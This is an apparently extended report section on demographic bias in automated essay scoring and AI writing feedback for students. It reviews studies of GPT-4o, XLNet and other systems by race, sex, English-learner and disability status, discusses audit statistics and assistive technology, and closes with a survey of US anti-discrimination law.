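Later studies tested software that learns from scored essays, and found that its design affects which students it favors. *A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three designs on writing by upper elementary students. One used features chosen by people, one used a neural network that worked from the text, and one combined the two. The three showed different biases by sex, race and socioeconomic status. All the essays came from a single assignment, so these particular biases may not recur elsewhere. Still, a fair result for one product is weak evidence that another is fair, even if both learned from the same essays.

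Litman and colleagues used three definitions of fairness that later researchers have adopted. The first requires the software's squared errors to be equally large for each group. The second requires any overscoring or underscoring to be the same for each group. The third, a form of score matching, requires this among students with the same human score.

Bias can depend on the task as well as the design. *Analyzing Bias in Large Language Model Solutions for Assisted Writing Feedback Tools* (Baffour, Saxberg and Crossley, 2023) tested the winning models from the Feedback Prize, a series of public competitions held in 2021 and 2022. It compared their accuracy by race or ethnicity, economic disadvantage and English-learner status. Models that identified the parts of an argument, such as a claim or a piece of evidence, showed minimal bias, while models that judged how effective each part was showed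 moderate bias. A tool might therefore identify thesis statements equally well for all groups but judge their effectiveness less accurately for some.

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* reports on nine scoring models tested with 20,626 essays from the PERSUADE collection. Economic status was most often linked to bias, especially in models trained on essays from the same assignment they later scored. For race, the study compared White students with all other students. Such a comparison can miss a bias that raises Asian American students' scores and lowers Black students' scores, because the two effects partly cancel out.

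In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) examined the groups separately. They trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, on PERSUADE essays and had it score 10,356 others. Kappa was 0.864 between XLNet's scores and the human scores, compared with 0.745 between two human raters. The overall standardized mean difference between XLNet's scores and the human scores was −0.01. On two assignments, however, XLNet's scores exceeded the human scores by more than the customary limit, with differences of 0.22 for driverless cars and 0.16 for mandatory extracurricular activities.

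Among students with the same human score, Black students received automated scores 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students, and girls received scores 0.06 higher than boys. Only these two differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both are small. The standard deviation was about one point, so a gap of 0.07 is like taking one point from 7 in every 100 Black students. The Black–White gap varied by assignment, from 0.03 in favor of Black students to 0.29 against them, but it was not significant on any single assignment.

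Kwako and Ormerod also checked whether XLNet's internal representation of an essay, the numbers it calculates a score from, contained information about the writer's group. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict the group from those numbers. Agreement (kappa) between predicted and recorded groups was below 0.4 in every case except English-learner status in essays on distance learning, where it reached 0.75. The same assignment had provided the clearest evidence that GPT-4o could infer a writer's language background.

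The weak signal elsewhere may have little to do with identity. The researchers didn't adjust for essay quality, so a classifier could do better than chance by predicting that low-scoring essays came from low-scoring groups. They also point out that information can be present in the model without affecting the score.

### The trap in score matching

Comparing groups of students with the same human score can make unbiased software look biased, because the score is partly random error. A rater may be generous one morning, or a second rater may see merits that the first one missed. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. The correlation between two raters' scores for the same essays is an estimate of reliability.

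Suppose that human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.85. One group's essays have a true average of 3.5 and another's have a true average of 3.0, where an essay's true score is the average it would get from a very large number of raters. If the scores in each group are roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate of an essay's true score is:

expected true score = reliability × human score + (1 − reliability) × group average

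For an essay with a human score of 4, this gives 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 3.5 = 3.925 in the first group and 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 3.0 = 3.850 in the second. Software that measured true quality perfectly would therefore score the second group 0.075 points lower, even though the human rater gave every student in the comparison a 4.

The reason is that essays with a true score a little below 4 are more common in the lower-scoring group, and some of them got a 4 through a generous rating. The software doesn't repeat the rater's luck. In general, the gap that unbiased software shows after matching is:

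expected gap = (1 − reliability) × true gap between the groups' averages

To apply this to Kwako and Ormerod's results, a reader needs the group averages in PERSUADE and the reliability of its scores. The paper reports that White students averaged 3.42 and Black students 3.12, while girls averaged 3.43 and boys 3.20. Both gaps are smaller than the half a standard deviation in the example.

The reliability of the published score is less certain because the score may come from one rater or combine two. Zhang and colleagues describe it as one rater's and cite a correlation of 0.75 between the two raters, which would be the reliability of a single rating. Kwako and Ormerod call it the final score. If it combines both ratings, the standard formula for averaging two raters gives a reliability of 2 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or 0.86.

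Some evidence suggests that the reliability of a single rating is above 0.75. If it were 0.75, the correlation between software scores and single ratings shouldn't exceed its square root, 0.87. On one assignment, the scoring models that Zhang and colleagues trained reached 0.90. That assignment may have been easier to score consistently than the others, so the table gives the expected gaps for both reliabilities.

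| Groups compared | Gap in human scores | Expected gap, reliability 0.86 | Expected gap, reliability 0.75 | Gap found for XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White students | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Hispanic and White students | −0.34 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Asian and White students | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Economically disadvantaged and other students | −0.67 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
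| English learners and other students | −0.66 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Students with and without disabilities | −0.61 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.07 |

The gaps in human scores are in points, and the gaps found are in standard deviations. The expected gaps are calculated as if one point equaled one standard deviation, which is roughly right because the standard deviation was between 0.81 and 1.20 points on the seven assignments that Zhang and colleagues used.

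Random error in the human scores could therefore explain a little over half of XLNet's Black–White and girl–boy gaps at the higher reliability, and all of both gaps at the lower reliability. Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet magnified the differences already present in human scores. But random error would produce the same pattern, since the gap it creates always favors the group with the higher average. Only the result for Asian students is clearly in the opposite direction, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

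XLNet could still be biased. If human raters share a tendency to undervalue Black students' essays, the undervaluation counts as part of the true average here, and a model trained on their scores will learn it.

A second human rating of each essay would help to separate random error from bias in the software. Researchers can match students on the first rater's score, then compare the second rater's scores across groups. Any gap between groups in those scores can't come from the software. If the software's scores show a similar gap, it has added no detectable bias of its own, but if the gap is much larger, it probably has. The public version of PERSUADE includes only one score per essay, so outside researchers can't use it for this test, but a school can run the test with a few hundred of its own essays and two teachers who score them independently.

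Another option is to compare the average difference between machine and human scores in each group, without matching. Ratings that are generous or harsh by chance then largely cancel out within each group. But without matching, compression can again look like bias, which makes the best-known result on GPT-4o hard to interpret.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

*Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), a study from ETS, looks at how GPT-4o scores essays when it gets a rubric but no scored examples. The figures here come from The Hechinger Report's account of a June 2024 draft and may differ from those in the published article. GPT-4o scored 13,121 PERSUADE essays from 1 to 6 using the human raters' scoring guide. The prompt didn't mention race or ethnicity.

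GPT-4o gave much lower scores than the human raters, averaging 2.8 compared with their 3.7. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters, and about 0.9 points each for White, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang thought the extra penalty for Asian American students clearly seemed unfair, but they didn't know its cause.

Compression is an obvious possible explanation, because Asian American students were the strongest writers in the set and GPT-4o rarely gave top scores. Human raters gave a 6 to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. GPT-4o also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the raters had given a 5.

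Compression could be large enough to explain the average score GPT-4o gave Asian American students. If GPT-4o gave the average essay 2.8 instead of the human raters' 3.7, and shrank every distance from that average to two-thirds, Asian American students would go from 0.6 points above the average in the human scores to 0.4 above it in GPT-4o's, at 3.2. This matches the average GPT-4o gave them, even though the calculation doesn't use ethnicity.

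The same calculation fits the other groups less well. A reader's comment below the article notes that GPT-4o's scores were about 77% of the human ones for White students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. If each group lost about 0.9 points, the human averages must have been around 3.9 for White students and 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students. Shrinking all distances between scores to two-thirds would have lowered White students' average by about 0.2 points more than the other two groups' averages, but all three apparently fell by about the same amount. GPT-4o may have compressed mainly the highest scores, or Black and Hispanic students may have lost more than compression alone would explain. The figures are too heavily rounded to tell which explanation is right.

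Matching students on human scores would be a good test here because Asian American students had the higher average, so unbiased software should score them slightly above White students with the same human score. If GPT-4o still scored them lower, neither compression nor random error in the ratings would explain the gap well.

It is also unclear whether the penalty would persist with a better prompt. The Hechinger Report suggests that adding a few sample essays to the prompt or slightly changing the instructions might reduce or remove it.

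### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a test published in March 2025, Burleigh and colleagues did give GPT-4o sample essays. Its scores were then much closer to the human averages, with small or negligible differences for every student group. But they still bunched at 3 and 4, and none was a 6. The lack of sixes is less striking than in the ETS study, because the researchers told GPT-4o in the prompt that only 0.61% of essays earn a 6, which would be about 32 of the roughly 5,200 essays.

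Burleigh and colleagues conclude that demographic bias was minimal, but they treated a difference as practically important only if it reached half a standard deviation. That is more than three times the customary limit for a gap between human and machine scores, so a difference they call small could still fail an ordinary audit.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o scores between groups. The largest gap, 0.71 standard deviations, was between Asian/Pacific Islander and Black students. This comparison alone can't show bias, because human raters also scored the two groups differently. The researchers suggest comparing students with work of equal quality as a next step.

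A tool that gives nearly every essay a 3 or a 4 can harm students even if it doesn't favor any group. Burleigh and colleagues argue that a tool could still be unfair if students from historically underperforming groups don't get the high scores that a human teacher would give them. Scores this close together also make it hard for a teacher to find the students who need the most help.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) tested newer models on younger students. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG) scored 541 informative essays by third- and fourth-graders on national parks and crabs. The language models did best when the prompt included the rubric, five scored essays and a description of the rater's role, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.46 with the simplest prompt to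 0.72 with the fullest one, and Claude's from 0.30 to 0.69. The table gives the best result for each model.

| Software | Kappa, all students | Kappa, English learners | Kappa, other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

All four systems agreed less well with human raters on English learners' essays, but lower agreement doesn't always mean larger errors. GPT-4o's squared errors were almost the same size for both groups, so its lower kappa for English learners may reflect less variation in their scores, as in the earlier example with variances of 1.2 and 0.6. PEG's squared errors were significantly larger for English learners, so its lower kappa for them is better evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

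After Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score, English-learner status still explained about 1% more of the variation in each language model's errors. They interpret this as a subtle bias. Random error in the human scores could account for part of it, because the groups' true averages probably differ. That part should be small, though, because two human raters agreed closely on the 57 essays they both scored, with a kappa of 0.91.

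Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compared scores by race and ethnicity. For each of seven PERSUADE assignments, they trained a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, on scored student essays. These models tended to give Asian/Pacific Islander students higher scores than human raters did. On the driverless-cars assignment, the gap was over 0.2 standard deviations, twice the limit. Each assignment's test set contained only 15 to 43 of these students, so the size of any single gap is uncertain.

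ETS found the opposite with GPT-4o. The Hechinger Report mentions another reversal, in which a scoring system based on BERT, an earlier language model, overrated Asian American students' answers on a reading test. Software trained on human scores may be rewarding length. Kwako and Ormerod report that in PERSUADE, Asian/Pacific Islander students averaged 504 words per essay and White students 427, although the two groups' average human scores were nearly equal. A model that has learned that longer essays usually score higher would overrate the longer ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these models.

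Zhang and colleagues looked at which words most influenced their models' scores. In the driverless-cars essays by Asian/Pacific Islander and White students, these included "driverless", a word from the assignment. The model gave a 3 to one essay that repeated such words. The human rater gave it a 1, and the researchers agreed with the rater. Adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data reduced the overrating of Asian/Pacific Islander students on all seven assignments.

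The newest general models in these comparisons date from 2025, and later ones could differ from human raters in either direction.

### Why fair scores do not guarantee fair comments

Suppose two essays each get a 3 from a human rater and a 3 from the software. The first student receives comments explaining how to answer a counterargument, and the second receives comments correcting commas. Kappa, the standardized mean difference and score matching would all show perfect results, because none of them uses the comments.

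Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, propose checks for scoring software, such as confirming that adding ten random typos barely changes the score, and comparing the average error across groups. They state explicitly that the checks all need a number or a category as output and so don't apply to written feedback.

An auditor can still use score matching to choose which comments to compare. For example, they can take essays by English learners and other students that received the same score from human raters, and count how many of the tool's comments for each group concern the argument. Two ratings per essay would make the matching more accurate. If experts have also marked the most serious weakness in each essay, the auditor can record how often the tool's feedback covers it for each group.

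## Checking the results for English learners and students with disabilities

When an auditor compares feedback by race or sex, two groups should get similar results if their essays are equally good. This standard is harder to apply to English learners. Districts identify them because tests show that they need support in English, and essay scores partly measure skill in English, so even a fair tool should give them lower language scores on average. A gap is more suspicious if it also appears in scores for evidence, or if it is larger than the errors in the essays can explain. The same is true for students whose disability affects their spelling. Both kinds of status can also entitle a student to different teaching, so it may be unfair to give these students the same comments as everyone else.

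The categories also combine very different students. English learners range from recent arrivals to students about to leave the language-support program. Because districts reclassify students once their English is good enough, the group keeps losing its strongest writers, and its average stays low even when the teaching works well. "Students with disabilities" is even broader, including students with dyslexia, autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and hearing loss. If a tool scores 15 students with dyslexia 0.3 points too low and 15 autistic students 0.3 points too high, the average error for the group is zero.

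### How much 30 students can show

A school may have only 30 English learners. Suppose each of them writes one essay, and experts find that the tool's comments address the main weakness in 70% of the essays. The 95% margin of error for *n* students is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The margin of error is 16 percentage points for 30 students and 4 points for 600. For an average scoring error, the margin is 1.96 × s / √n, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the tool's scores and human scores. The table uses *s* = 0.7 score points.

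| Invented result | Plausible range with 30 students | Plausible range with 600 students |
|---|---|---|
| Comments address the main weakness in 70% of essays | 54% to 86% | 66% to 74% |
| Tool's scores match human scores on average | 0.25 points too low to 0.25 too high | 0.06 points too low to 0.06 too high |

With 30 students, the school can't tell whether the tool meets the usual limit of 0.15 standard deviations for the gap between human and machine scores. Comparing two groups is even harder because both results are uncertain. An auditor needs about 350 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% in one and 60% in the other.

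Collecting ten essays from each of the 30 students helps less than it seems to, because essays by the same student tend to have the same strengths and problems. Combining results from several schools that use the same version of the tool is better. A counterfactual test also needs fewer essays, because differences between students cancel out. With only 30 students, a teacher can read every comment, which may reveal a problem that an average would not.

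### When nobody mentions that the student is an English learner

The most direct evidence on the quality of comments for English learners is fairly reassuring, though it comes from an old model. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (Steiss et al., 2024) sampled 200 students in grades 6 to 12 from two districts in Southern California. Fifty were English learners, 50 were former English learners whom their districts had reclassified as fluent, and 100 had always counted as fluent. The students had read historical sources and written about why the Montgomery Bus Boycott or the Delano grape strike succeeded.

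Experienced educators and writing researchers commented on the essays after three hours of training, and the research team then had ChatGPT 3.5 comment on the same essays. The team asked it for two or three specific suggestions in a friendly tone and did not mention language status in the prompt. Trained raters scored both sets of comments from 1 to 5 on five qualities: use of the criteria for a historical argument, clear directions, accuracy, choice of priorities and supportive tone.

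The human comments were better than ChatGPT's on everything except use of the criteria. The biggest difference was in choosing what the student most needed to work on, where the human comments averaged 3.92 and ChatGPT's averaged 3.09. One student wrote that Rosa Parks had handed out flyers. The human evaluator suggested checking the source, because Jo Ann Robinson had probably handed them out. ChatGPT had the same sources but missed the mistake, and advised the student to explain what was on the flyers.

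Steiss and colleagues found no significant difference by language status in the quality of either the human comments or ChatGPT's. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that an English-learner label shifts comments toward grammar. Steiss and colleagues gave ChatGPT no label, and a tool can give English learners comments of ordinary quality until someone mentions their status. They also measured the quality of comments, whereas Tan and colleagues counted words about grammar. The choice of model probably doesn't explain the different results, because Tan and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5.

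However, the study could have missed a moderate difference between English learners and fluent students. The ratings of ChatGPT's comments had a standard deviation of about one point. With 50 English learners, 100 fluent students and the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons, a gap had to exceed about 0.4 points to count as significant. The study could therefore have missed a difference as large as the 0.38-point gap between people and ChatGPT in clarity of directions.

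The study did find differences by essay quality, which could affect English learners indirectly. ChatGPT's tone was less supportive on low-scoring essays (3.56) than on average ones (4.10), but its feedback was more accurate on low-scoring essays (4.42) than on high-scoring ones (3.31). Suppose 40% of English learners and 10% of fluent students wrote low-scoring essays, and the rest wrote average ones. English learners' average for tone would then be about 0.16 points lower, a difference too small for this study to detect, even though the students who wrote low-scoring essays would have received noticeably less supportive comments.

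The researchers also dropped two essays of less than a sentence because ChatGPT gave no feedback on them, although the human evaluators had instructions for such essays. A student who has just started learning English, or who finds it very hard to begin writing, may hand in a draft this short. A school's audit should count an empty response as a result, because leaving these essays out makes the tool look more helpful to such students than it is.

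### Scores by first language

English learners also differ in their first languages, and an average for the whole group can hide differences between speakers of those languages. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) looked for such differences in 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The writers took the test in 2006 and 2007 to show their English proficiency, so they aren't typical of English learners in American schools. Gayed used Google's Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, trained further on 480 other TOEFL essays with human scores.

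The public collection doesn't include the original human scores, only each essay's band (low, medium or high). Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken together, than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points on a scale that runs to 5. German speakers did best relative to their band, and Korean and Japanese speakers did worst.

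The model put 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays in the right band, compared with 76.5% of German speakers'. But among essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model agreed with the raters on only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers, compared with 85.6% of those by German speakers. The model tended to score Japanese speakers lower, which made it more accurate on their weak and medium essays and much less accurate on their strong ones. Overall accuracy hid this gap, so an auditor should check strong writers in each group separately.

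The study can't show how much of this is bias. The high band covers human scores from 4.0 to 5.0, and 61% of German speakers' essays were in it, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. Within that band, the German speakers' essays were probably better on average, so a fair model would score them higher. Random error in the human ratings adds to the effect, as it does in score matching.

A rough calculation estimates how much these two causes could explain. It fits a bell curve to each region's shares of essays in the three bands, estimates the average score within each band, and assumes that the human scores have a reliability of 0.8. Neither the bell curves nor the reliability comes from Gayed's paper.

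| Band from human raters | Share of European-language essays | Share of East Asian-language essays | Gap in the model's scores | Gap a fair model might show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 49% | 63% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| High | 43% | 22% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On these assumptions, real differences in proficiency and random rating error account for about half to two-thirds of the gap. They would explain nearly all of it only if the reliability were as low as about 0.5. Some bias seems likely, but the result depends on assumptions that nobody can check without the original scores. As Gayed points out, those scores or a second independent rating of some of the essays would help settle the question.

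Unequal training data is a less likely explanation. The model was trained on similar numbers of essays by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), yet it scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high. Gayed summarizes an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), in which a GPT-3.5 scoring model also overrated German speakers most among four language groups. This suggests the pattern isn't limited to Gemma.

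Even in a collection this large, some groups have too few essays to measure accuracy precisely. Only 15 essays by German speakers were in the low band, and the model placed three of them correctly, an accuracy of 20%. With so few essays, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 45%.

### Younger English learners

Huang and Wilson, whose scoring tools all agreed less well with human raters on English learners' essays in grades 3 and 4, also compared scores for six separate traits. After controlling for the human score, English-learner status was still related to GPT-4o's errors in scoring the development of ideas, and to Gemini's and Claude's in scoring organization. The differences were not mostly in conventions, the trait that covers grammar and spelling, as would be expected if the tools had trouble only with errors in English. The relationships were weak, with status explaining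 at most 2.6% of the variation in any trait, but they are a reason to check scores for content as well as language.

The human raters also disagreed more about essays by English learners. Their scores for the development of ideas were about a quarter of a point further apart, on a five-point scale, than for other students, a bigger difference than the scoring engine PEG showed on the same trait. The second rater scored only 57 essays, probably about 23 of them by English learners, so the estimate is rough. It still suggests that people may find it harder to agree on how good an idea is when the English is difficult to follow, which would make human scores a weaker standard for this group.

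*Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners* (Wilson and Huang, 2024) had earlier checked essay scores against a different standard, students' results on other tests. It used data on 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5 to examine how well human scores and automated scores from MI Write, a classroom writing product, predicted results on a state writing test for all students and a writing test for English learners. If a tool's scores predict results less well for English learners than for other students, they are probably less informative about English learners' writing. Other tests are not a perfect standard either, because their scoring may also be biased.

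Accurate comments can be of little use to a young English learner who can't understand them. Language Magazine notes that English learners in upper elementary grades may find automated feedback harder to interpret and apply, and so benefit less from it, but that there is little US research on this. A school can check whether students understand a comment by asking a few of them to explain, in their own words or in their first language, what they should do in response.

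### The few studies on disabilities

The best evidence on disability and automated scores comes from a study of an older kind of software and unusually successful students. Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, compared GRE essay scores for applicants with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. On average, human raters and the automated engine gave similar scores in every group, even though the groups differed in essay length and number of spelling errors.

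The similar averages are encouraging, because software that counts features could easily have penalized short essays and spelling mistakes more than people did. But scores that were too high for some students and too low for others could still average out. The applicants had also finished or nearly finished college, so their results are weak evidence of how the software would score an eighth-grader whose spelling makes some words unrecognizable. A language model may also treat the same essay quite differently from a feature-counting engine.

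There is very little evidence about the quality of language models' comments on essays by students with disabilities. No published study appears to have compared the comments given to dyslexic or autistic school students with those given to other students. *Improving Writing Feedback for Struggling Writers* (2024) is one of the few studies that include students with disabilities. It used two versions of ChatGPT, each with four prompts, to respond to essays by struggling writers, some of whom had disabilities. The researchers supplied characteristics such as grade level, disability and English-learner status, but found that the comments did not reflect them.

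That seems to conflict with the Stanford experiment, in which labels changed the comments. The difference may be partly due to method, because the researchers read the responses for themes and could easily have missed the average shifts in wording that the Stanford team counted. The prompts and model versions may also have mattered. A lack of adjustment is reassuring if the label would only have produced simpler comments, but not if the student's plan calls for an adjustment that the tool failed to make.

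*Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills* (Hoff, Grünke and colleagues, 2026) studied how students with learning disabilities used ChatGPT's comments. Six ninth-graders in Germany wrote for five sessions without ChatGPT and five with it, repeated the cycle, and then wrote for one more session without it. Their averages ranged from 33 to 49 words per text in the first phase without ChatGPT and from 134 to 170 in the second phase with it. Ratings of text quality also rose, and both measures fell when the researchers took ChatGPT away after the first five sessions with it.

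ChatGPT's comments may not have caused all of this improvement. In the ChatGPT sessions, students also got structured tasks, help with planning, worksheets and time to revise, while the ordinary sessions had unstructured writing tasks after mindfulness exercises. The quality ratings are also hard to interpret, because several early averages are below 6, which should be the lowest possible total on a rubric with six parts scored from 1 to 5. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether students with disabilities gained more or less than others would have.

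Its most useful finding for schools is about access to ChatGPT's comments, which the students at first had difficulty processing. In response, the researchers loaded six standard questions onto the students' tablets and gave them a worksheet for choosing up to three suggestions. Each question asked for an answer "in simple language", but the questions were about demanding matters such as the order of ideas, the structure of the text and the depth of the essay, and none was about spelling.

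### Spelling, dictation and assistive technology

A tool processes only the text that a student submits, and the way she produces that text can change it a great deal. Suppose a student with dyslexia types "definately" for "definitely". If she leaves it, the tool can comment on the misspelling. If a spellchecker changes it to "defiantly", the word is spelled correctly but makes no sense in the sentence, and the tool may comment on her reasoning or vocabulary instead. If she dictates the essay, most of the spelling errors disappear, but the text may have missing punctuation, long spoken sentences and confusions such as "their" for "there".

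A feedback tool could judge the same student's essay differently depending on whether and how the spelling was corrected. An auditor can test for this by submitting the essay as typed, after spellchecking, and after a person has corrected only the spelling. The scores for evidence and the comments on the argument should be much the same for all three versions. The auditor should also confirm that the misspelled version is understandable, since readers can't give credit for evidence they can't make out.

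Time limits also affect the text the tool receives. AI SCORE, which the University of Kansas describes in *Students, educators see a path to better writing*, gives students one minute to plan and nine minutes to write before it scores and comments on their work. Schools use it with students with and without learning disabilities. A student who spells or types slowly will give the tool less text to comment on, so the school should check whether extra time changes the feedback.

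Violini (2026), in *Disrupting the Writing Process*, notes that a fixed path from ideas to proofreading can also frustrate students with disabilities, such as a student with ADHD who has trouble organizing and prioritizing tasks. The fixed stages of Khanmigo's Writing Coach may be difficult for a student who needs to go back and forth between them.

Students must also be able to use the comments with their assistive technology. If a product links a comment to a sentence only with a colored highlight, a blind student's screen reader may read out "This sentence is unclear" without indicating which sentence. Quoting the passage in the comment solves this. Some spelling comments make no sense when read aloud, because "change 'there' to 'their'" sounds like an instruction to change a word to itself. The tool could add that the student needs the spelling that means "belonging to them".

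The best check is to have students who use assistive technology, such as screen readers, try to revise an essay with the tool. Someone should record whether they can find the passage each comment refers to, explain what the comment is asking for and make the change. A vendor's statement that its website works with screen readers doesn't show that the tool's comments work with them.

### Telling support from lowered expectations

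Suppose a tool makes more grammar comments on an English learner's essay, or uses simpler words with a student who has a learning disability. To judge whether this helps, an auditor can first ask a teacher who doesn't know the student's status to mark the essay's errors and its most serious weakness before seeing the tool's comments. If the essay has 20 verb errors, comments on them are a response to the writing, but if it has only two and the tool comments mostly on grammar once it is given the student's status, the tool is responding to that status.

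The comments also have to be accurate. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) reports that language models' feedback on learners' errors was rated highly, but even the best system's feedback was not completely factual. Most of the feedback was also direct, which in language teaching usually means that it gives the correction instead of a hint. The human feedback differed noticeably in this respect. A direct correction is often the quickest way to help a student who doesn't know the rule, but a student who could have found the mistake herself learns less from it. English learners may also be less able than other students to recognize a wrong correction.

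An auditor can test whether a tool responds to the writing itself by comparing its comments on essays with many errors and essays with few, with no student labels attached. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) gives reason to doubt that current tools adapt well to differences in writing. The researchers compared feedback from six language models with an expert teacher's, using categories such as mistakes, clarification, elaboration and praise. The teacher's feedback changed significantly between draft stages in five categories, the best model's in only three, and some models' in none. Some models did adjust to stronger and weaker students, but only in the categories they used most. If a tool's comments barely change with the number of errors but change a lot when someone adds the label "English learner", the extra grammar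 help is unlikely to be support suited to the student's writing.

The next step is to compare the comments with the student's plan, the written goals and adjustments the school has agreed for her. Spelling feedback fits a plan with a spelling goal. But it conflicts with a plan that bars teachers from marking spelling in drafts, as some may do so that the student can concentrate on her ideas. If the plan doesn't mention a need, the auditor should look for evidence of one in the essay before accepting a change as support.

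Simpler wording should be checked closely, because a tool can simplify its own comments or advise the student to simplify her essay. The comments that Tan and colleagues got with a learning-disability label were simply worded and also advised simpler writing. Plain language can make a comment usable. Advice to write shorter sentences is reasonable if the student's sentences are confusing, but if they are clear, it sets a standard below what she can already do.

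Steiss and colleagues describe instructions for human evaluators that include a good example of how to support students while keeping expectations high. If an essay has no evidence, the evaluator can advise the student to add some and offer the sentence starter "According to the [Source]". The student gets help with the English but still has to find evidence that supports her claim. An auditor can check a tool's comments for this by asking what the student would have to do to follow each one. Two comments that both ask her to explain how a quotation proves her point are equally demanding, even if one uses simpler words, but a comment like "Great start! Try a shorter sentence" is less demanding.

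Support should also change as a student's needs change. An English-learner label can stay in a school's records all year, while the verb errors that justified extra grammar comments in September may be rare by March. An auditor can compare the tool's comments on essays from both months to see whether the grammar help has decreased along with the errors.

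## What anti-discrimination, disability and AI law asks of schools

No US federal law deals specifically with automated essay feedback, but general civil rights laws, most of them decades old, apply to schools whether a person or a program writes the comments. No court appears to have ruled on such feedback yet, so applying these laws to it requires reasoning from other kinds of cases.

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that harms one group more without adequate justification. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration withdrew the federal rules against disparate impact by race and national origin in schools, so whether a family can do anything about a biased tool now often depends on which kind of discrimination is involved.

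### The main federal laws

| Law | What it requires | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Programs that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, color or national origin. | Anyone can complain to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR). Students can sue over intentional discrimination. |
| Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 | Education programs that receive federal money may not discriminate by sex. | Anyone can complain to OCR, and students can sue. |
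| Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 | Programs that receive federal money may not discriminate by disability. Public schools must meet disabled students' individual needs as adequately as other students' needs. | Anyone can complain to OCR. Parents can also ask for a hearing or sue. |
| Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Public schools may not discriminate by disability, with or without federal money, and must communicate as effectively with disabled students as with others. | Anyone can complain to OCR or the Justice Department, and students can sue. |
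| Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) | Public schools must give each eligible student special education under a written individual plan designed for appropriate progress. | Parents can ask for a hearing and then sue. Anyone can complain to the state. |
| Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 | Public schools must take "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers that keep students from participating equally. | Students or the US attorney general can sue. |

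These laws bind the school but usually not the company that sells it software. The regulations under Title VI and Section 504 also cover discrimination through contractual arrangements, so a school is still responsible for discrimination when a vendor's product writes the comments.

### A teacher tells the tool a student's race

If a teacher types "This student is Black" into the prompt and the comments contain more praise and fewer requests for evidence, as they did in the Stanford experiment, this is disparate treatment. It counts as intentional because she used race to decide what kind of feedback the student would get, even if she felt no dislike and hoped to be encouraging.

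OCR has often used a three-step test for such cases. The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* described the test in November 2024. The department has since withdrawn that document, but the test comes from older case law. OCR first asks whether the school treated a student differently from a similarly situated student of another race. If so, the school must give a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. OCR then asks whether that reason is the real one or a pretext.

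The first step is unusually easy to prove with software, because a family's expert can run the same essay many times with each racial label. This is a closer comparison than any two real students could provide. At the second step, the school might say it was responding to the student's writing goals. The expert can test this by removing the goals and the race from the prompt separately. If the comments change only when the race is removed, the goals were not the reason.

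Public schools must also obey the Constitution's equal protection clause, which lets the government classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly tailored means. Using race to make comments more encouraging would almost certainly fail this test. A White student's parents could also complain if classmates of other races got warmer feedback on similar work.

This is the one case where federal enforcement has probably become more likely. *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (Ma, 2026) reports that the administration has threatened to punish schools for considering race at all in their policies and practices.

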